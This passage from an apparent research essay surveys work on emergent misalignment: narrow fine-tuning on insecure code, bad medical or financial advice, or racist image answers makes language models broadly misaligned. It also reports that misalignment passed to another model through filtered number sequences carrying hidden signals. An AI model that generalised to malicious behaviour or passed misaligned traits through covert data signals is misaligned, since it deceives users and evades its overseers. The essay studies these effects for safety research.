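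Training on other narrow subjects, such as bad medical advice and recommendations of extreme sports, has similar effects, according to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026). In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial material raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. *Knowingly Wrong* reports that Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different narrow subjects changed internally in nearly the same direction, and later argued that models learn the broad lesson because it is easier to learn than the narrow one. If so, the explanation resembles Langosco and colleagues' suggestion that agents tend to learn stand-in goals simpler than the intended ones.

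Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier studies reported that a little good training quickly reverses the damage, but this recovery largely disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for response length. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misbehaviour varied across questions and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted where it would appear.

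Only Gulati and Raval come close to testing whether a better grasp of the physical world would prevent any of this. They trained Gemma 3 4B, a small model that accepts images, on racist answers to questions about photographs of faces. Another model then rated its answers to unrelated questions from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question. The average was 70.7 for questions with pictures and 41.2 for questions in text alone. The ability to see evidently didn't protect the model. But the harmful training used pictures, which may be why questions with pictures brought out more of the misbehaviour. Recognising faces is also very different from knowing how cloth or cardboard behaves, so the study doesn't test physical grounding in the sense that Glenberg or Rane and colleagues mean.

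Grounding may still not help. A model that writes insecure code on demand probably has the concept of a security flaw already, and handling towels would not teach it when to avoid such flaws. A defender of concept alignment could reply that the relevant concepts are harm and honesty, not absorbency. But Rane and colleagues accept that grounding is often not enough for people to agree on complex concepts such as love or democracy.

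More human-like concepts might even make the problem worse. Someone who learned that a programmer was secretly sabotaging his customers' software would expect him to be untrustworthy in other ways, because people group such behaviour together. A model that had learned the same grouping from human text might therefore generalise from insecure code to malicious advice. This is speculative, but it fits the finding that different kinds of bad training move models in the same direction.

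*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment that a model's understanding of objects can't easily explain. The researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every answer containing a number with unpleasant associations, such as 666 or 911, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too, although its training examples contained no bad advice and no objects to understand.
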